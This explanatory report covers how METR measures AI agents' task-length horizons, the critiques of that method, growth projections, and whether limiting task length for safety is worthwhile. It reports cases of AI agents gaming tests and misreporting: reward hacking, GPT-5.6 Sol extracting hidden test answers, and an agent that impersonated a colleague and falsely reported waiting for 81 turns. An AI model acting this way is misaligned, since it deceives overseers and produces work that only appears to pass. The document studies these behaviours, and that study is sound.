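# How Long a Task to Give an AI Agent: Growth in Long-Task Ability and the Cost of Keeping Tasks Short for Safety

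## What a long task is, and why anyone would keep agents to short ones

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and businesses have since tried them in customer service, sales and finance. Agents can now finish much longer tasks without help than they could a few years ago. Some researchers see a danger in this and have proposed limiting agents to short tasks. A task-length limit is any rule or design that keeps tasks short for safety, whether it restricts the size of the task, the length of the run or how far into the future the agent's goals may extend.

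### Agents, harnesses and episodes

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when other software turns some of that text into actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages to other agents. The agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and a record of what has happened, then proposes an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software runs the command and adds the output to the record. The model reads the longer record and proposes the next action. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is finished or the software ends the run, perhaps because time or budget has run out.

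Engineers call the surrounding software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for developers, lists the parts of a harness as the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of context, which is the text the model can read at once. A harness may also save notes for later, retry a failed command, or ask a person for permission before the agent deletes anything.

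Papers differ on whether "agent" includes the harness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses the word only for the part that picks the next action. The survey also reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. Any figure for the length of task an agent can complete therefore describes a model in a particular harness, and a company can change that figure without changing the model.

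Developers teach models to act over many steps largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the finished attempt, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers repeat this over a great many tasks. An episode is the behaviour that one score covers, usually a complete attempt from the starting state to success, failure or a time-out.

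In long episodes, the agent often receives a score only at the end. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) points out that this makes it hard to tell which of several hundred actions earned the score. It also notes a safety problem, which is that a score that depends only on finishing the task will not penalise any needless risks the agent took along the way.

A model can also score well in a way that the task's designers did not intend, which is called reward hacking. For example, if a model must copy customer records into a new table and the test of success counts the rows, the model can pass by filling the table with blank rows. Agents do this in tests as well as in training. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of results from a Berkeley research group that evaluates AI models, describes how the group routinely checks for reward hacking.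 Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review those runs before METR settles the scores.

### Four kinds of length

The word "long" has at least four meanings when people apply it to an agent's work.

**Human time** is how long a skilled person needs for a task. If a programmer needs two hours to find and repair a fault, that is a two-hour task, even if an agent does it in five minutes. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and times them on its test tasks. It compares these professionals to a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the project might be quicker. METR then rates agents against the professionals' times. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time of the tasks on which METR predicts it will succeed half the time.

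**Run time** is how long the agent itself works, by the clock. Anthropic measured it in Claude Code, its programming agent, by timing each turn from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and roughly one in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes other set-ups, in which agents make progress over hours, days or weeks and resume where they left off.

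**Number of steps** is the count of actions or decisions. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of steps between its start and completion. A run may contain many more steps than the task needs, because repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into one of eighty, as Wang and colleagues observe. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent never copied the code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

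An agent's **planning horizon** is how far into the future it looks when it chooses actions for their consequences. The idea is older than language models. *1.5 Agent Design Space*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's (2023) textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a dog, which comes when called to get a reward soon afterward but plausibly never acts for a goal months away, while a person may work hard now for a holiday next year. The textbook calls an agent that looks only one step ahead "myopic". A log of an agent's run shows the number of steps and the run time, but an observer has to infer the planning horizon from what the agent does.

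Harder jobs tend to need more steps and more time, so these quantities often rise together, but they can also diverge widely. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and look up less. An agent may take forty minutes to do a job that takes a person eight hours. Anthropic compared the run times of turns in Claude Code with METR's estimate that its model Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. The two figures are compatible because METR's describes the difficulty of work that the model can do alone in a test, while a turn in Claude Code ends whenever the agent stops to ask the user something.

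Many small jobs also do not add up to a long task. By METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one and work at once. A search through ten million words for a single passage can be divided in the same way. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what was tried before. Short working sessions make this kind of task harder because someone has to pass the history of earlier attempts from each session to the next. Splitting the thousand mathematics problems into separate sessions loses almost nothing, since none depends on the others.

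Planning horizon can also differ from the other measures of a task's length. An agent might spend a week sorting a mailbox and choose every action for its immediate effect, or it might answer a single message in ten seconds with wording chosen to influence a contract due next year.

Anyone who wants to limit task length therefore has to say which measure of length they mean. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, focus on the planning horizon and argue that regulators should not let developers build agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, would limit the number of consecutive actions an agent can take on its own. A time-out in the harness limits run time, so a one-hour time-out would still allow a job that takes a person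 eight hours if the agent can finish it in forty minutes.

### What a limit trades away

Much of the value of agents comes from long tasks. Someone who has to describe each ten-minute job, wait for it, check it and describe the next one may save little time over doing the work themselves. An agent that can do a whole day's job frees most of that day. Agents are starting to manage work of that size. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own use of coding agents, estimates that success on research tasks of four to eight human hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. Those answers cover agents in general, so they don't show how much the researchers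 value longer tasks alone, but they do suggest that a strict limit on task length would be unwelcome to the people who use agents most.

Longer tasks also allow errors, misread instructions and unwanted aims to develop further before a person looks. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to read the logs of 95 failed runs and found that the typical fault entered less than a fifth of the way through, but its visible symptom came much later. Agents can also stop following their instructions. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how often agents broke a safety rule stated many turns earlier when nobody was trying to trick them. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was 11.5%. Cohen and colleagues have a more serious worry, that a capable long-term planner would have an incentive to deceive the people in charge of it. A person could in principle approve every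 action, but this becomes less practical as the number of actions grows. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and in 67% on highly complex ones. Limiting task length brings a person back sooner but gives up some of the work an agent could have done alone. Whether the limit is worthwhile depends on how much danger the extra length adds and how much useful work the limit prevents.

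### An illustrative case

A hypothetical firm wants an agent to move its billing records from an old database to a new one. A skilled engineer would need eight hours for the job. The agent, which has a 50% time horizon of twelve hours, might need forty minutes and a few hundred steps.

Twelve hours is a realistic length for a long task in 2026. METR gave that estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR has since tested a stronger model, and warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

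Because eight is less than twelve, the agent should have a better than even chance of success if the migration resembles the tasks in METR's tests. It may not resemble them, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while a firm's billing records follow conventions that its staff may never have written down. For example, a negative amount might have meant a refund until 2019 and a correction since then.

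The firm could let the agent do the whole job in one run and have an engineer inspect the finished database. This takes the least staff time. But if the agent misreads the negative amounts in the first few minutes, the mistake will spread through every table before anyone looks. If the new system has already started sending invoices, the mistake will reach customers too.

The firm could instead split the job into four short runs, to export the records, convert them, load them and compare the totals, and have an engineer check the work after each. The engineer then has a chance to catch the misreading at the conversion stage. But each run needs its own instructions and review, and the runs depend on one another. If the totals disagree at the end, the fault may lie in the conversion, and the agent comparing the totals will have only the information about the conversion that somebody passed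 on to it.

The firm could also refuse to use the agent for a job of this size. An engineer would then spend a working day on the migration and might misread the negative amounts too.

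## Measuring the longest task an agent can finish

METR estimates an agent's 50% time horizon from its successes and failures on a fixed collection of tasks, mostly in software, each rated by how long it takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. METR has since enlarged the collection, but the procedure is much the same.

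### From a collection of tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks. Sixty-six of them take a person less than a minute, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take between one minute and thirty hours. The other seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. In one task, which resembles a small piece of the billing migration, the agent works out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, then writes a program to do it. This takes a person about 56 minutes. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the agent has to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster without breaking anything. Every task comes with instructions and files, and code scores the result.

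METR pays professionals to do the tasks in the same computing environment as the agents, and records their screens to prevent cheating. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, which is the nth root of the product of n times. Attempts of two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours, where an ordinary average would give five. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because people's times tend to differ by multiples, and because it predicts agents' success better. If nobody has succeeded under timed conditions, a researcher estimates the length. The eight-hour research problems have no set point at which they are complete, so the pass mark is the average score of people who worked on them for seven to nine hours.

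The agent then attempts the same tasks. METR chooses a harness by trying the model on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the agent six independent times on each task (Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs). Each run counts as a pass or a failure. METR also checks for reward hacking and normally counts a run as a failure if the agent cheated.

Agents pass fewer tasks as the tasks get longer. METR describes the decline by fitting a logistic curve to each agent's results, with the logarithm of human time along the horizontal axis. The curve has the equation

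P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls with length. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever the slope. The odds of failure are (t/h)^b to 1, so with a slope of 0.8, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.7.

METR finds the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks are closely related, such as making a 3-by-3 crossword and a 5-by-5 one, so METR groups them into families and gives less weight to each task in a large family. To get a confidence interval, it repeats the fit on thousands of random resamples of the families, tasks and runs.

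### The migration on the curve

Suppose the firm's agent has a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.8. For the eight-hour migration, (8/12)^0.8 is about 0.72, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 0.72), or about 58%.

The equation can also give the length of task that goes with a chosen success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For 80% success, the task length is 12 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 2.1 hours. For 99%, it is 12 × (1/99)^1.25 hours, or a little over two minutes. On this curve, an agent that can probably do a whole day's job would be almost certain to succeed only at tasks that take a person a couple of minutes.

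The 99% figure deserves little trust, because it depends heavily on the slope. Alexander Barry's research note for METR (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 4.6 that imply a slope of about 0.6 when the model has a curve to itself, and about 0.84 when all models share one slope. Small changes of this kind hardly affect the forecast for the migration, but they move the 99% point from seconds to minutes:

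| Slope b | Success on the eight-hour job | 80% time horizon | 99% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 56% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 0.8 | 58% | 2 hours 7 minutes | 2 minutes 18 seconds |
| 1.0 | 60% | 3 hours | 7 minutes 16 seconds |

The 99% point would also change with a different type of curve. Under the half-life model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), it would be about ten minutes if the chance of success halved with every twelve hours of task length.

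Measuring a 99% horizon would require a larger and more reliable set of tasks, not just more data of the present kind. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR on the method's limitations (2026), estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, which is more than METR has in its whole collection. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to pass, even a perfect agent would pass only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

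With a logistic curve, results on short tasks also affect the estimate for long ones. Barry showed this by altering the results for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. A few surprising failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, so it reached 50% later.

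The 58% is an average across tasks of this length, and the agent's chance of success at this particular migration may be much higher or lower. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same tendency across 26 AIs. When an AI attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So if the firm's agent fails at the migration once, the firm should expect its chance of success on a second attempt to be lower than 58%.

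### Few long tasks, and rough guesses at their length

The measurements are weakest for long tasks, which matter most to anyone setting a limit for a strong agent. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised collection of 228 tasks. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours.

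The task times are rough even where METR measured them. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. Barry's rough correction would lower the 50% horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though he thinks the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

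A handful of tasks can also change a model's measured horizon a lot. Most of METR's tasks are private, to keep them out of training data. When Barry left out the public ones, most models' 50% horizons moved by no more than 5–10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few public research problems that involve optimising something, which this model is particularly good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Leaving out the public tasks would still have been reasonable, and with a slope of 0.8 it would lower the forecast for the migration from 58% to 48%.

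Revising the task collection also changed some estimates by about this much. When METR moved to the new collection, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to chance.

These problems partly explain why the interval around the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With the slope held at 0.8, an agent at the bottom of that interval would have a 41% chance of completing the migration, and one at the top 84%. The upper end is especially uncertain because, as Lee explains, to bracket a model's ability METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection. In a progress report for February 2026, METR called the collection nearly saturated. It added the warning about measurements above 16 hours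 in May, when it published a result for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Scoring an agent that cheats

A horizon also depends on what METR counts as success. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

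METR usually counts runs with cheating as failures, which gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. This interval was so wide because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research.

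The usual rule of counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, since an agent that steals the answer to a problem might have been able to solve it. Counting the theft as a success overstates the model's ability, because the agent might also have been unable to solve the problem. The usual rule makes more sense for the firm with the billing records, because a migration that only appears to pass its checks is no use to the firm, however able the agent is. But METR also believes that the wording of the task and the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the figure under this rule may not hold for the firm's own set-up.

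METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve the report. METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Whether equal multiples are equal progress

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian asked whether the two should count as equal. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve that could rise at different rates but never fall, and fitted it to the results of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks. Their fuller model also allows each task to be harder or easier than its length would predict.

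The fitted curve is close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a half-hour task in METR's collection is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new models by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fit. The predictions were more accurate than the straight-line model's on all twelve measures, although for most individual AIs the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the improvement came from AIs from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The curves are nearly the same for the strongest AIs, so the flat stretch doesn't change the forecast for the migration.

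It isn't clear why the stretch is flat. Part of the reason may be the fixed overhead people face on short tasks. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A twelve-minute task may therefore take longer than a six-minute one partly because its instructions are longer.

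Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each AI from its results. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own model's horizons did. METR's chart may be a good record of which AIs are more able and by how much, even though the times on its axis are less dependable. Horizons of several days also call for caution. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues for tasks longer than 30 hours, and the curve might flatten or steepen there too.

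Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold because it ignores variation among tasks of equal length. That correction would cut the firm's 80% horizon from 2.1 hours to about 13 minutes. But Nguyen and Fithian's fuller model includes this variation and gives almost the same success curve as the simpler method for the strongest AIs, which is evidence against so large a correction. Some of the alternative curves that Barry tried raised the 80% horizon, by as much as a factor of two. The firm would be unwise to treat two hours as a safe length based on the formula alone.

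### Objections to the measure

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about rapid AI progress, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that METR has no data for 95% or 99%, although reliability has been the main weakness of these systems. Kwa agrees that a horizon of a given length doesn't mean every shorter task can be delegated, and notes that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR defends the 50% figure on the grounds that it can be estimated from the available tasks. Since 50% and 80% horizons have grown in similar ways, METR expects horizons at higher levels to do the same. That is a reasonable guess about growth, but we can infer little from it about how long a task an agent can complete today with 99% reliability.

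Marcus's earlier essay, *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but argues that rating their difficulty by the time people need is a flawed premise. One task, writing a program that matches payments across currencies and time zones, takes people nearly 24 hours. Barry concedes that human time is a very imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model. Within METR's collection, though, it predicts success fairly well. Kwa and colleagues found that average success fell steadily with the logarithm of human time, and Nguyen and Fithian call the relationship strong overall, apart from the flat stretch.

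Human time predicts an agent's success less well on other tasks. OpenAI found no correlation between the price of freelance programming jobs, which ought to reflect the hours they take, and a model's success at them, and Kwa doesn't know why. He also reports that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. The twelve-hour figure therefore applies to software and closely related work, and is the wrong basis for an office assistant's limit.

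Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects the measure altogether, partly because he considers the tasks unrealistic. Code scores them automatically, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and little changes in the environment unless the agent changes it. On the half of the longer tasks that METR rated "messier", no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Kwa and colleagues had listed these weaknesses themselves. They answer that success was lower on messy tasks but improved at a similar rate, which supports the trend more than any particular horizon.

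Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. Of 35 HCAST task families that he could identify in the original study, 11 had public solutions and another ten consisted of public tasks. Barry's test of the newer collection partly addresses this concern, because most models did not do noticeably worse on the private tasks, as they should have if memorised answers had been driving the results. However, Barry counted as public only the tasks that METR itself has released, so the test could miss answers elsewhere on the web.

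A larger problem is the group of people METR timed. HCAST tasks had only about three successful attempts each, and METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional contacts, paying them $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Witkin argues that most of them had a financial reason to work slowly, because they were paid by the hour and only the fastest person on each task earned the bonus for beating the others. Slower work would make the tasks look longer and the agents more capable.

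Kwa and colleagues say contractors also had the opposite incentive, to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task that paid more. METR left out the resulting failed attempts, which probably makes long tasks look shorter than they are, because failures are most common on those tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their curve to the contractors, they got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid for up to eight hours per task. They consider that figure artificially low.

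*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November 2026, found that taking the failed human attempts into account raises agents' horizons by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widened METR's confidence intervals by only 14%. Witkin had also pointed out that the intervals treat human times as exact, and had predicted that the missing uncertainty would be enormous. Systematic error could have a larger effect. If METR's contractors were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals usually differ from one another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people.

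Witkin's most practical objection is that METR's task lengths, and so its horizons, are inflated because contractors who are new to a project work more slowly than people who know it. Witkin cites a test in which Kwa and colleagues gave some real problems from METR's own code to contractors and to the staff who maintained it. The staff were 5 to 18 times faster, and one repair took a staff member 5 minutes and a contractor 81. METR accepts that its times probably overstate what an expert would need, and says that a horizon describes the work of someone new to a project. Agents did about as well on the problems from METR's code as the contractors' times would suggest, and worse than the maintainers' times would suggest.

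METR's answer makes the measure consistent, but the firm's forecast still depends on whose time its estimate of eight hours describes. If a contractor new to the database would need eight hours, the forecast of 58% holds. If the estimate is instead for the firm's own engineer, who has worked with the billing records for years, a contractor might take 40 hours or more. On the same curve, the agent's chance of completing a 40-hour task is about 28%. The multiple of five comes from a handful of problems in one organisation's code, so the firm can't rely on it, but it would do well to check whose time it has estimated.

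## Projecting the trend

The twelve-hour estimate is for a model that Anthropic released in February 2026. A firm that sets a rule for its agents will probably still be applying it to a newer model a year later, so it needs some idea of how fast time horizons grow. METR finds that they grow exponentially, doubling every few months. The doubling time depends on which models and tasks METR counts, and this makes a large difference to a projection one year ahead.

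### From seconds to half a day

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% time horizon of a few seconds. Lee gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The table shows estimates for some later models on METR's revised collection of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
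| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

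The figures in all but the last row are from January 2026. METR corrected an error in its calculations that March, so its current figures for the older models may differ somewhat. Most neighbouring models have overlapping intervals, but their order is more certain than the overlap suggests. The intervals show how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas these models attempted largely the same tasks.

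In May METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The result was roughly 16 hours, according to the newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer, so this figure is better treated as a minimum. Longer tasks would help measure beyond it, but they are expensive to prepare. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

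### The November 2026 update

METR added longer tasks in its update of 20 November, in which Kinniment and colleagues tested public models. Horizons on tasks that a program can check were still growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months.

The update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on these. When asked to design new evaluations of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But there is no comparable doubling time for hard-to-check tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

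The likely reason for the gap is reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics. It works best when a program can score each attempt immediately, whereas a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly reports faster recent progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find a speed-up on a fourth, WeirdML V2, but had too little early data on that measure to be sure. The 3.6-month figure is therefore a reasonable guide to work like the billing migration, where a program can compare totals, but is little help in predicting how soon an agent could decide which database the firm should buy.

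### How the doubling time fell

METR gets the doubling time by plotting the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. In March 2025 this gave a doubling about every seven months since 2019. Growth already seemed to have quickened, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible doubling time of four months in 2024. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it recalculated the trend from three starting dates:

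| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The choice of starting date changes the projection by more than a factor of two. The choice of tasks matters less, but revising them still shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The revision lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. The trend since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

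The November doubling time of 3.6 months is good evidence that fast growth has continued, but weak evidence that growth has become faster since January. It is shorter than the earlier figures of seven and four months, but at about 110 days, it is longer than the 89 days METR had already found for models since 2024.

Part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may also come from the way METR measures length. GPT-4o had a horizon of five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had a horizon of an hour. Much of that rise fell between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of tasks for AIs stays flat, so a modest gain in ability could have produced it. This can't explain the growth since then, which was all above 30 minutes. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon rose about twelvefold in a year, doubling about every three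 months. The doubling time over that year would be nearly five months if the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 were at the bottom of its interval, and about two months if it were at the top.

Errors in the human times affect the trend much less than they affect any single horizon. If every task really takes half as long as METR believes, every horizon halves but the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A percentage error that grows with task length would affect the trend more, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people.

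The trend also looks slower at a higher success rate. On the old tasks, the 50% horizon tripled between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, from about an hour and a half to 4 hours 49 minutes. The 80% horizon rose only from 20 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*) to 27 minutes (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*). These figures fit poorly with METR's view that the two horizons grow at similar rates. In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, one reader noted that the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 lay close to the straight line through earlier models, and others suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. If they are right, a firm that needs reliable work should expect slower progress than the headline doubling time implies.

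### A year ahead

If a horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

A twelve-hour horizon that doubles every seven months grows to about 39 hours in a year, after 1.7 doublings. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows to about 120 hours, after 3.3 doublings. These are about one and three forty-hour weeks of work. The next table adds the other doubling times and the two ends of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6.

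| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 17 hours | 39 hours | 220 hours |
| 131 days | 37 hours | 83 hours | 460 hours |
| 3.6 months | 53 hours | 120 hours | 670 hours |
| 89 days | 91 hours | 210 hours | 1,100 hours |

Uncertainty about today's horizon widens the range of forecast horizons even more than the choice of doubling time does, but it has less effect on dates. If the estimate of today's horizon is off by a factor of two, the date when agents reach a given horizon shifts by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months if growth is fast and seven months if it is slow. The trend is therefore more useful for estimating when agents will manage a week's work than for estimating exactly what they will manage next February.

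Today the agent has about a 58% chance of completing the eight-hour migration successfully. If the slope of its success curve stays at 0.8, that chance would rise to 78% after a year of slow growth or 90% after a year of fast growth. The firm's 80% horizon, now about two hours, would rise to seven hours with slow growth or 21 hours with fast growth. These projections assume that the firm replaces its agent with the best one available.

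### Why the growth might be exponential

METR argues for an exponential mainly because it fits the data. Kwa and colleagues found that it fitted the models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where growth will stop. That is a good reason not to fit an S-curve, but it doesn't show that growth will never level off.

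There is also a theoretical argument. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, set out a simple version. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one wrong with probability ε, and a single error ruins the task. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is (1 − ε)^n. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate q and solving for n gives

n = ln(q) / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln(q) / ε

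The approximation holds when ε is small. An agent with a 1% error rate per step can complete about 69 steps with a 50% chance of success, and one with a 0.5% error rate can complete about 138. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, however good the agent already is, even though an improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step would look minor on an ordinary test.

In many experiments, a model's error follows a power law in the amount of computation used to train it, so each halving of the error requires multiplying that computation by the same factor. Developers have increased training computation exponentially over time. Error then falls exponentially, and because the horizon is inversely proportional to error, it grows exponentially.

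This explains the shape of the curve better than its speed. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that, on a standard scaling law, halving the error takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. *METR Time Horizons* cites an analysis by Whitfill and colleagues that puts past growth in compute at three to four times a year. At that rate, the horizon would take more than three years to double. Even if better algorithms make effective compute grow tenfold a year, as the essay suggests it now does, a doubling would take about two years. Something else must have helped agents improve so quickly. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is an obvious candidate. Another is the ability to notice and repair mistakes, which the simple model leaves out because it treats every error as fatal.

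### What could slow it or speed it up

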